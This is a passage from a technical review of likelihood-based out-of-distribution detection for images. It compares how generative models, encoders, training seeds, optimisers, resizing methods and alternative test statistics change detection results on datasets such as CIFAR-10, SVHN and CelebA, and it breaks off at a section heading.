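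The verdict also depends on how finely the model divides the data. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an accurate model of the breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog appears far more out-of-distribution than any cat. This difference is useless for detecting animals of other species. A model that distinguished only dogs from cats would give the two equal probability.

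They also tested the ratio argument on features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image in its later layers. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, with one cluster per class and a shared covariance matrix, to the features that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes from ImageNet photographs. They then moved the covariance in steps towards the identity matrix, which treats the features as varying equally in every direction. At each step, the model fitted the training data worse but became better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes that ImageNet lacks.

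The fitted covariance gives great weight to directions in which training features vary little, but out-of-distribution images may not differ in those directions. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of this kind of detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting them required out-of-distribution examples, and directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

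RealNVP flows trained on CelebA provide similar evidence, since their detection of CIFAR-10 eventually declined as their likelihoods improved. The ratio argument implies only that a better fit need not improve detection, and neither experiment shows that a better fit generally makes it worse.

Li and colleagues extend their objection to typicality. A sample from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian has a distance from the centre close to √d, and the average of its coordinates is close to 0. The centre has a typical average but a highly atypical distance. A vector of 3,072 ones has a distance of exactly √d, but its average is 55 standard deviations from 0. A typicality test therefore requires someone to choose which property to check. *The Signal in the Noise* similarly reports that continuous flows map foreign images to noise vectors that are highly atypical in ways the likelihood doesn't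 capture.

### Likelihoods of learned features

If pixels are the wrong coordinates, a density model might do better on features. Järve and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on labelled images. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of the classifier's training images and computed likelihoods with the deterministic version of the diffusion process. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the one-sided AUROC was 0.93 for SVHN, 0.92 for MNIST and 0.86 for CIFAR-100. Most pixel models trained on CIFAR-10 score far below 0.5 for SVHN.

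Density models still disagreed when fitted to the same features. The table gives average one-sided AUROCs for "near" foreign datasets, which resemble the training data, and for "far" ones. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The Gaussian has a separate variance for each feature, and the kernel density estimate places a small bump of density on every training example.

| Density model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
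|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The diffusion model is the best of the four on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it does worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. The features contained enough information, since a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples reached 0.93 on the far datasets. Moving from pixels to features therefore corrected a well-known reversal, but the verdict still depended on the density model.

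Even within the diffusion model, the choice of score affected the result. When Järve and colleagues scored images by the Gaussian log-density of the final noise vector, without the volume term, the AUROC on the far datasets for ImageNet-200 rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses a similar method. A pretrained encoder computes features for both training and foreign images, but the diffusion model trains only on the features of the training images. Unlike the Gaussian and the Gaussian mixture in the table, the diffusion model assumes no particular form for the distribution of the features.

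Järve and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of density-based detection depends on the space in which one measures density, and that the method is not intrinsically flawed. This is compatible with the ratio argument, which implies that success depends on how the out-of-distribution data happen to be distributed in the chosen features. Järve and colleagues differ more from Li and colleagues on whether a better fit improves detection. They found that better density models detected better, except on ImageNet-200, whereas the Gaussian mixtures of Li and colleagues detected better as their fit worsened. But Järve and colleagues compared different kinds of density model, while Li and colleagues deliberately distorted the covariance of a single kind.

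### What the encoder decides

Features come from a trained network, so the verdict can also depend on which network is used. Li and colleagues compared networks using a classifier's confidence in its answer as the score. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, a ResNet-18 missed 71% of texture pictures and the largest DINOv2 model missed 48%. Confidence is not a density, but a classifier computes it from the same features that a density model would use. Using features therefore probably shifts part of the verdict's dependence from the density model to the network that produces them.

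An encoder that retains fine visual detail may have the same weakness as pixels. The diffusion transformer that Li and colleagues tested works on compressed codes rather than pixels, but those codes must preserve enough detail to rebuild the image. The model often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, which helps explain why its loss failed to flag them as out-of-distribution.

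A pretrained encoder can also carry information about the foreign data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet. Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers, using each classifier's confidence as the score, and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for models whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly differed from that of the other models. A density fitted to such features uses only training images, but the features already reflect what the foreign images look like.

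Unlike an invertible change of coordinates, an encoder can also discard information that a detector needs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a Gaussian detector fitted to the features had an AUROC of 0.54. Larger encoders lose less, but even with the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on features from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as a limit on every detector that uses those features, although a nonlinear classifier might have separated the two datasets better.

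## Whether architecture, training or image preparation causes the disagreement

The Glow, PixelCNN and VAE models that gave different results on NotMNIST letters in 2019 differed in more than architecture. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one network of each type on FashionMNIST. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, was RMSProp for Glow and the VAE and Adam for PixelCNN. The VAE trained for 200,000 steps and the other two for 100,000, and Glow's initial learning rate was a tenth of the others'. Any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement. So could chance, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order.

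### What the error bars measure

The small error bars from 2019 don't rule out chance, because they come from reshuffling the test images, not from retraining. Measuring the effect of chance requires training the same network several times with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) did this in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* for a hierarchical VAE with three layers of codes, training it five times on each of two datasets. The table gives single-image AUROCs with their standard deviations across the five runs.

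| Pair | One-sided test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.063 ± 0.001 | 0.871 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.535 ± 0.001 | 0.550 ± 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.249 ± 0.015 | 0.506 ± 0.025 |

Retraining hardly changes the results on the colour pairs. The typicality result varies about nine times as much across seeds on FashionMNIST against MNIST as on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so a seed effect measured on one pair can't be assumed to apply to another.

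Other repeated runs also gave fairly stable results. The five PixelCNN++ models that Zhang and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST had a standard deviation of 0.004 on the one-sided test. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained their Glow-based detectors with three seeds and called the results relatively stable. The standard deviations ranged from 0.001 to about 0.03, though these detectors use more than the plain likelihood. *DUO* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0004 and 0.017 over five seeds for its diffusion-based detector, but each figure is for an average over three foreign datasets, which hides some of the variation on single pairs. A seed can also control the noise that a diffusion detector adds to its test images, so variation across seeds need not come from training.

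Detectors based on classifiers seem less stable. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares image classifiers trained from different seeds, including five copies each of two standard networks on ImageNet, and finds high variance in how well they detect foreign images. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) runs 1,000 trials per dataset, each holding out some classes as foreign, and calculates which method would have won if a researcher had run only five of them. The winner among the three leading methods depended largely on chance. In research on text, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) criticizes earlier studies for mostly judging methods on a single trained model, and varies both the seed and the length of training. Most comparisons of generative models still use one trained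 model of each type.

### Training choices at equal likelihood

Bergamin and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed in one training choice but fitted new data about equally well.

| Training data | Model | Bits per dimension | Foreign data | Typicality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 2.75 | MNIST | 0.83 |
| FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++, no dropout | 2.72 | MNIST | 0.76 |
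| FashionMNIST | Glow, RMSProp | 3.04 | MNIST | 0.48 |
| FashionMNIST | Glow, Adam | 3.02 | MNIST | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++, trained by Bergamin and colleagues | 2.94 | SVHN | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++, downloaded | 2.94 | SVHN | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Glow, RMSProp | 3.62 | SVHN | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Glow, Adam | 3.62 | SVHN | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical VAE | 3.87 | SVHN | 0.87 |

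On FashionMNIST against MNIST, changing Glow's optimiser moves the AUROC by 0.22, from slightly worse than chance to moderately good. The average Glow and the average PixelCNN++ differ by slightly less, 0.20. The optimiser still matters with two images per batch, where the AUROC is 0.62 with RMSProp and 0.85 with Adam.

Each optimiser had only one run, so part of the 0.22 difference could be chance. If Glow varied as little between seeds as the hierarchical VAE did, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.035, and a difference of 0.22 would be very unlikely by chance alone. But nobody has measured Glow's seed variation on this pair.

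The optimiser makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce Choi and colleagues' WAIC result on this pair, neither Adam nor early stopping, both used in the original experiment, changed the outcome. In Bergamin and colleagues' tests, two checkpoints of the same Glow, saved at different points in training but with equal likelihoods, differed by 0.012 under RMSProp and 0.007 under Adam.

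The gap of 0.22 between PixelCNN++ and Glow on this pair is the best evidence that architecture matters, because it is far larger than any effect of seed, optimiser or checkpoint measured on the pair, and the downloaded PixelCNN++ gives similar results to the one that Bergamin and colleagues trained themselves. But the two types of model also differ in how well they fit CIFAR-10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of fit. The hierarchical VAE fits worse than Glow but detects out-of-distribution images equally well, which suggests that fit isn't the whole explanation.

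Their hierarchical VAE for clothing doesn't belong in the FashionMNIST half of the table because it was trained on images reduced to pure black and white, on which it scored 0.43 bits per dimension. Its typicality AUROC of 0.49 for digits therefore reflects a change in the data as well as in the model.

### Resizing CelebA

CelebA's photographs measure 218 by 178 pixels, so researchers have to shrink and crop them to compare them with CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and Lanczos resizing uses a wider weighted average that keeps edges sharper. Bergamin and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining them, on CelebA images resized by each method. Each cell gives the AUROC for the one-sided test, then for the typicality test.

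| Model | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| Glow, Adam | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.82 |

With bilinear resizing, the typicality test does slightly better than chance under PixelCNN++ and worse than chance under Glow. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the test detects the faces well under both models, with almost identical results. Changing only the resizing method can therefore create or remove a disagreement between the models.

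Resizing accounts for 89% of the variance in the typicality AUROCs, including those of the downloaded PixelCNN++. The model accounts for 8%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 3%. These shares are calculated from the published figures; Bergamin and colleagues don't report them. They apply only to these five models and three resizing methods, but they show that comparing CelebA results across studies means little unless the studies prepared the images in the same way.

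The resizing method may explain why published results for Glow on this pair conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a one-sided AUROC of 0.53, while Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.91. Bergamin and colleagues got 0.53 with bilinear resizing and about 0.93 with nearest-neighbour resizing. They caution that differences in implementation and training may also have contributed.

The direction of the effect fits the view that likelihood depends mostly on how well a model predicts each pixel from those nearby. Blended pixels resemble their neighbours and are easy to predict, while nearest-neighbour resizing leaves abrupt jumps that are harder to predict. The grainier faces therefore get lower likelihoods, which makes them easier to tell from CIFAR-10.

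The problem also occurs outside CelebA. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that widely used benchmarks shrank only the out-of-distribution images, using nearest-neighbour resizing, which made them grainy. Switching to bilinear resizing lowered measured detection performance more than sorting the images by content did. Enlarging images blurs them instead, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) finds artificially high AUROCs when only one of the two datasets needs enlarging, because the detector can recognise the blur. To remedy this, the paper first shrinks the higher-resolution images to the size of the others, then enlarges both sets.

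*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes resizing as a fingerprint. Its experiments shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarge it again, and keep only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified an image's source dataset with 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% on the images themselves. But the differences also contain the original's fine detail, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of resizing.

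Resizing is unlikely to have caused the disagreement over letters, because FashionMNIST, MNIST and NotMNIST all come as 28 by 28 images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN also share a size, 32 by 32.

### Exact likelihoods, bounds and single terms

Glow and PixelCNN return exact likelihoods, while a VAE or a diffusion model usually returns a bound on the likelihood or part of that bound. Comparing these families therefore changes the score as well as the architecture. A bound must also be estimated from random draws, and the number of draws can affect detection. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* uses 20 draws per image to estimate its bound when testing for out-of-distribution data, and reports that more draws only improve detection.

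Dauncey and colleagues used one draw of noise per image for their diffusion model, then repeated the experiment with five draws to check that choice. They saw little or no improvement overall, but the results on individual pairs changed a great deal. The table gives typicality AUROCs for batches of five images.

| Pair | Diffusion, one draw | Diffusion, five draws | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against ImageNet32 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
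| GTSRB against CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB against SVHN | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet32 against CIFAR-10 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Across all twenty pairs, the AUROC differs by 0.14 on average between the one-draw and five-draw results for nominally the same diffusion detector, but by only 0.06 between the one-draw diffusion model and Glow (both averages calculated from the published tables). Averaging more draws should remove noise from each image's score, so it is hard to see why it would make detection of ImageNet32 under the CelebA model collapse. Something else, such as the trained model, may have differed between the two experiments.

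### SVHN's training and test images

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's training and test images do not come from the same source, although researchers usually assume this of a dataset. They drew random subsets of 10,000 images and compared them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a standard classifier. The distance was 3.3 between two training subsets and 16.7 between a training subset and a test subset. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

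The mismatch affects likelihoods. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on SVHN's training images, and both models gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, apparently because the test set contains a larger share of easy images. After the researchers pooled the two sets and split them again at random, the distance between the training and test subsets fell to 3.3, and the training images got slightly higher likelihoods than the test images, as expected.

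When a typicality test uses SVHN as the training data, its results depend on where the validation images come from. SVHN's test images are easier than its training images. If the validation images come from the official training set, the threshold does not account for this difference, and large batches of ordinary house numbers may fail the test. Nalisnick and colleagues took their validation images from the official test set, so their threshold already accounted for it. With a Glow model trained on SVHN, their test flagged at most 2% of house-number batches.

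When SVHN is the foreign dataset, the official test images probably get somewhat higher likelihoods than a random sample of all house numbers would. That could make results differ between studies that use different parts of SVHN, but it can't explain why two models in one study disagree if both are tested on the same images.

### Two Glow models trained on CelebA

The clearest case of one architecture giving two verdicts is Glow on CelebA and CIFAR-10. With the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues used, the two datasets had almost the same average score, and the typicality test failed completely. With the Glow model that Dauncey and colleagues used, the average scores differed, and the AUROC rose from 0.77 on single images to 0.91 on batches of five.

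The two set-ups differ in several ways that might explain this:

- **Size.** Nalisnick and colleagues mention more than 2 million parameters for their Glow, and Dauncey and colleagues about 44 million for theirs.
- **Training.** Nalisnick and colleagues used batches of 32 images and RMSProp with a small learning rate. Dauncey and colleagues used batches of 64, in code that otherwise follows a public replication of the 2018 Glow.
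- **Reference value.** Nalisnick and colleagues measured distance from the average score of the training images, and Dauncey and colleagues from the average of held-out images.
- **Resizing.** Neither group's description of its set-up names the method used to shrink CelebA.

The choice of reference value matters most for large batches. In the 2019 test on whole datasets, new faces were farther from the training average than CIFAR-10 images were. Measuring from held-out faces instead would remove most of the new faces' distance, but it wouldn't help separate two datasets whose histograms peak at the same value.

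Resizing could cause the disagreement. CelebA is the training dataset for this pair, so the resizing method affects both what the model learns and how the test images score. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) demonstrates the effect on another kind of image generator, which was trained three times on a set of faces, shrunk with a different function each time. The choice of function greatly affected the training distribution, and crude methods left artefacts for the generator to imitate.

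Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Dauncey and colleagues noted that results can vary greatly with the model and the resizing method, so they ran the typicality test on their own models instead of comparing their new method with published results.

### How batch size and threshold change the comparison

Batch size can determine whether two models seem to disagree, even when the models and images stay the same. Suppose that the average score of foreign images differs from the training average by 0.5 standard deviations under model A and by 1 under model B, and that all scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The table gives the results of the typicality test at a 1% false-alarm rate.

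| Images per batch | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 12% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 16% | 72% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 47% | 99% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a fixed threshold, both models would appear to miss the foreign data in batches of two and to detect it in batches of a hundred, but their results would differ sharply in batches of ten. At 25 images per batch, the models have similar AUROCs but very different rejection rates.

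In the 2019 results on letters, Glow's verdict appeared to match PixelCNN's with two letters per batch, but it matched the VAE's with 25. Only the difference between PixelCNN and the VAE held at every batch size.

A strict threshold can also hide a disagreement between models. Suppose that the foreign scores have the same average as the training scores under two models, but their spread is equal to that of the training scores under the first model and half as wide under the second. The test flags 1% of the foreign images under the first model and almost none under the second, yet the AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.30.

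### A design that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by training each architecture several times on each dataset, preparing every image in the same way, and testing every pair. Each result would then be a sum of effects:

result = overall average + pair + architecture + seed + (pair × architecture) + (pair × seed)

The pair effect measures how hard a pair is across all models, and the architecture effect measures how well an architecture does across all pairs. The pair × architecture term captures disagreements in which the better model depends on the pair. The two seed terms measure how much results change when the same architecture is retrained with a different seed, one across all pairs and the other on a particular pair. If the pair × architecture term is no larger than seed variation alone would produce, the disagreement may be due to chance.

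With five datasets, four architectures and five seeds, the design needs 100 trained models and yields 400 results on 20 dataset pairs. Five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about 35%, and ten runs to within about 24%. Reshuffling the test images would be useful as a separate measure of sampling error. The design could also vary the resizing method and the optimiser. The bounds for VAEs and diffusion models would need enough random draws that repeating the calculation gave nearly the same score.

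AUROC is a poor quantity to analyse on its own because it can't exceed 1, so two models that easily separate a pair of datasets look identical. Recording the mean and spread of each dataset's scores, in bits per dimension, would avoid this and let readers estimate results for any batch size or threshold.

The single-image results of Dauncey and colleagues allow a rough version of the calculation. For Glow and the diffusion model across all twenty dataset pairs, the pair accounts for 97% of the variance in typicality AUROC and the choice of model for less than 1%, leaving a remainder of 3%. Adding their poorly fitting VAE changes the shares to 52%, 22% and 26%. These shares are again calculated from published figures. How much the model matters therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. Each type of model was trained only once on each dataset, so the remainder mixes real pair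 × architecture effects with chance.

A smaller experiment could settle the disagreement over letters. It would train Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE on FashionMNIST with both optimisers, using five seeds for each combination of model and optimiser. That makes thirty runs on small grey images, which need no resizing.

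## Whether other test statistics depend less on the model

The one-sided test and the typicality test both use only an image's log-likelihood. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many other statistics, often to fix the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A new statistic can fix that failure and raise the average AUROC over many pairs, yet its results can still vary just as much between models. Testing whether it depends less on the model requires comparing its results on the same pair under different kinds of model.

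### Ensembles scored by WAIC

WAIC, the score of Choi and colleagues, uses several separately trained models of the same type:

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

A low WAIC marks an image as out-of-distribution. The models should assign similar likelihoods to images like those they trained on but may assign different likelihoods to others, so the variance term lowers the score of unfamiliar images. Averaging over the models should also reduce the effect of any one model's peculiarities.

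Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate Choi and colleagues' success with WAIC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They found that the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. They also objected that WAIC has no rigorous justification as a measure of how well data fit a model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* tested WAIC under a VAE on the same pair and obtained an AUROC of 0.14, not much better than the 0.04 of the plain likelihood. WAIC also tended to rate new CIFAR-10 images as more suspicious than training images, with an AUROC of 0.63.

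The formula could produce such conflicts because it subtracts a variance from an average. The two have different units, so the ranking depends on the scale of the log-likelihood. Under the 2018 Glow, SVHN's average log-likelihood is about 2,290 nats per image higher than CIFAR-10's. If the models agree on CIFAR-10 and the formula is computed in nats per image, the variance cancels this lead when the models' values for SVHN have a standard deviation of 48 nats, or only 0.02 bits per dimension. If the formula is computed in bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to exceed 1 bit per dimension. It is not known whether this explains the failed replication.

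### Ratios to a second model

A likelihood ratio compares the trained model m with a second, more general model b:

score(x) = log b(x) − log m(x)

Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train b on perturbed copies of the training images, in which random values replace some of the pixels. They assume that an image consists of background and content. Both models learn the background, so it should cancel and leave the content. Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as b. The compressed length L(x), in bits, takes the place of −log₂ b(x):

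score(x) = −log₂ m(x) − L(x)

This is meant to remove the advantage that simple images have under any model.

Averaging the ratio over each dataset shows what it can and can't remove. The entropies cancel, which leaves

gap = [KL(q ‖ m) − KL(q ‖ b)] − [KL(p ‖ m) − KL(p ‖ b)]

The ratio thus removes what all models share and keeps the divergences, which differ between models. If b is a trained network with the same errors as m, those errors cancel too, but b can also add its own errors. A compressor is the same for every m, so the difference between two models' average gaps stays exactly as it was for the plain likelihood. The complexity correction can still make two AUROCs agree by moving both gaps so far above zero that both AUROCs approach 1.

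*Further Analysis* tested both ratios on two models trained on CIFAR-10, the larger of its two VAEs and a small PixelCNN++. The table gives AUROCs for six of the paper's ten foreign datasets.

| Foreign images | Trained background, VAE | Trained background, PixelCNN++ | Compressor, VAE | Compressor, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| CelebA | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
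| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-colour images | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a trained background model, the two families often give opposite verdicts. Over all ten foreign datasets, their AUROCs differ by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.18 for the one-sided likelihood test (both calculated from published results). The method was also hard to set up. With PixelCNN++'s standard settings, the ratio separated new CIFAR-10 images from training images with an AUROC above 0.9, when it should not have told them apart. Wang and co-authors therefore used the smaller network and trained it for only 20 epochs. They chose the amount of perturbation by testing on grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, so the method also needed a stand-in for foreign data.

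When the correction uses a compressor, the average difference is only 0.07, but on half of the ten datasets both AUROCs are at or near 1, where they can differ little. The correction also works well on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Dauncey and colleagues quote Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs for this pair as 0.967 under PixelCNN++ and 0.998 under Glow.

For faces, the correction roughly doubled the disagreement between two models. In the main experiment of *Further Analysis*, the plain likelihood for CIFAR-10 against CelebA has an AUROC of 0.88 under the full-sized PixelCNN++ and 0.64 under the smaller VAE. The corrected score has 0.86 and 0.39. One likely reason is that faces aren't simpler than CIFAR-10 images. In the comparison of compressors described earlier, the standard format FLIF needed slightly more bits for faces. Subtracting the file size therefore makes faces look less like outliers,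 which does more harm under a model that already barely separated them from CIFAR-10 images.

### Looking for structure in the residuals

The white-noise test in *Further Analysis* ignores how probable an image is and examines what the model failed to predict. An autoregressive model predicts each colour value xₜ from the earlier ones. The test takes the errors, scales them to unit variance and measures how strongly errors at a distance of l values correlate:

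Rₜ = (xₜ − E[xₜ | earlier values]) / standard deviation

Q = d · Σ ρ̂ₗ²

Here d is the number of values in the image and ρ̂ₗ is the estimated correlation at distance l. If the model is correct, errors on in-distribution images are uncorrelated and Q is small. Errors on out-of-distribution images have visible structure. For example, when a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicts a face, facial features show up in the errors. The test uses only distances that are multiples of 96, which in a 32 by 32 colour image link a pixel to those directly above it.

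The test should give steadier results because it needs only the average of each prediction, which is easier to learn than a full probability distribution. But a VAE doesn't predict pixels in sequence, so Wang and co-authors had to adapt the test by fitting a linear predictor to the errors in the VAE's reconstruction. Comparing model families therefore also means comparing two versions of the test.

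The next table summarises the six colour pairs of the main experiment under an autoregressive model and two VAEs. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among the three models on one pair. All figures are calculated from the published results.

| Test | Average AUROC | Average range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided likelihood | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
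| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| White noise | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Tests that are more accurate on average also vary more between models. The one-sided test's results vary little, but that doesn't make it a better test, because it is consistently wrong on the three SVHN pairs. The white-noise test varies most on two pairs. On TinyImageNet against SVHN, its AUROC is 0.62 under PixelSNAIL and 0.99 under both VAEs. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC is 0.97 under PixelCNN++ and 0.64 and 0.61 under the VAEs.

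Which statistic appears to depend less on the model changes with the choice of dataset pairs. On the ten foreign datasets of the earlier comparison, it is the white-noise test, whose results under the VAE and the small PixelCNN++ differ by 0.11 on average, while the two-sided likelihood results differ by 0.23. Much of the gap between these averages comes from black-and-white images, which the two-sided test detects perfectly under PixelCNN++ and misses under the VAE.

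One version of the test uses a linear predictor on the pixels instead of a deep model. It scores at least 0.90 on five of the six pairs and 0.67 on the sixth, CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Wang and co-authors take this as a sign that the benchmarks mostly measure differences in fine texture. When they tested CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it, the linear version scored 0.60, the PixelCNN++ version 0.58, and the VAE versions 0.84 and 0.80.

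### Several statistics at once

If every single score misses some foreign source, as Zhang and colleagues proved, combining scores might help. The density-of-states method of Morningstar and colleagues computes several statistics Tⱼ for each training image and fits a smooth density kⱼ to the values of each. A new image is suspicious if its values are rare:

score(x) = −Σ log kⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

The method extends the typicality test to more than one quantity and treats a rare value as suspicious whether it is high or low. But the quantities depend on the type of model. Bergamin and colleagues list three for Glow: the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of the noise vector and the volume term. They list five for a VAE, most of which describe the encoder's distribution over codes. A difference in results between the two types of model could therefore come from the models or from the choice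 of statistics.

Bergamin and colleagues restricted themselves to statistics that any differentiable model can supply. They paired typicality with the score statistic, a classical test from 1948:

S(x) = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

The vector g is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, so it describes how a training step on that image would change the weights. The Fisher information matrix F describes how large such gradients usually are and how their components vary together. For a large network, F is too big to invert, so Bergamin and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which they estimate from training images.

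Even under a perfect model, each statistic can miss anomalies that the other detects. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian whose mean is the only adjustable parameter. An image at the exact centre has a score statistic of zero, the least suspicious value possible, but the typicality test flags it. Conversely, if we take two samples from this Gaussian and flip the sign of every negative coordinate, their likelihoods remain typical, but the score statistic detects that together they pull the mean in one direction.

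Each statistic gets a p-value, the share of held-out images with a higher value, and Fisher's method combines the two:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

For example, two p-values of 0.04 give a score of 12.9. If the statistics are independent, about 1.2% of in-distribution images score higher. Independence seems a reasonable assumption, since the correlation between the two statistics under one PixelCNN++ was −0.014. Bergamin and colleagues also used the density-of-states method to combine the same statistics. The table gives single-image AUROCs, with two figures where they tested two versions of a model.

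| Pair | Statistic | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Hierarchical VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Typicality | 0.83, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.70 | 0.49 |
| | Score statistic | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | Fisher's method | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.94 |
| | Density of states | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Typicality | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Score statistic | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.73 |
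| | Fisher's method | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Density of states | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.82 |

On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the range across the five models falls from 0.35 for typicality to less than 0.1 for each of the other three statistics, and all five models now detect the digits well. This is the clearest case of a replacement that is both more accurate and steadier. (The paper's own figures for the VAE's typicality conflict: another table gives 0.83, but the average over five retrained VAEs was 0.51.)

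The models' disagreement shrinks less on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The score statistic narrows the range across models from 0.22 to 0.15, but mainly because it does worse than typicality under Glow and the VAE. Fisher's method recovers most of that loss but also brings back most of the disagreement.

The score statistic also varies more than typicality when the architecture stays the same. Over five retrained VAEs, its AUROC on this pair had a standard deviation of 0.026, about nine times that of typicality. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 between two checkpoints of one Glow with equal likelihoods, while typicality's barely changed. When Bergamin and colleagues fitted a mixture of 50 Gaussians to CIFAR-10, the score statistic's AUROC for SVHN was 0.35, which reverses the verdict, while typicality's was 0.68. They suspect that the mixture is too poor a model of CIFAR-10.

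### Gradient norms, layer by layer

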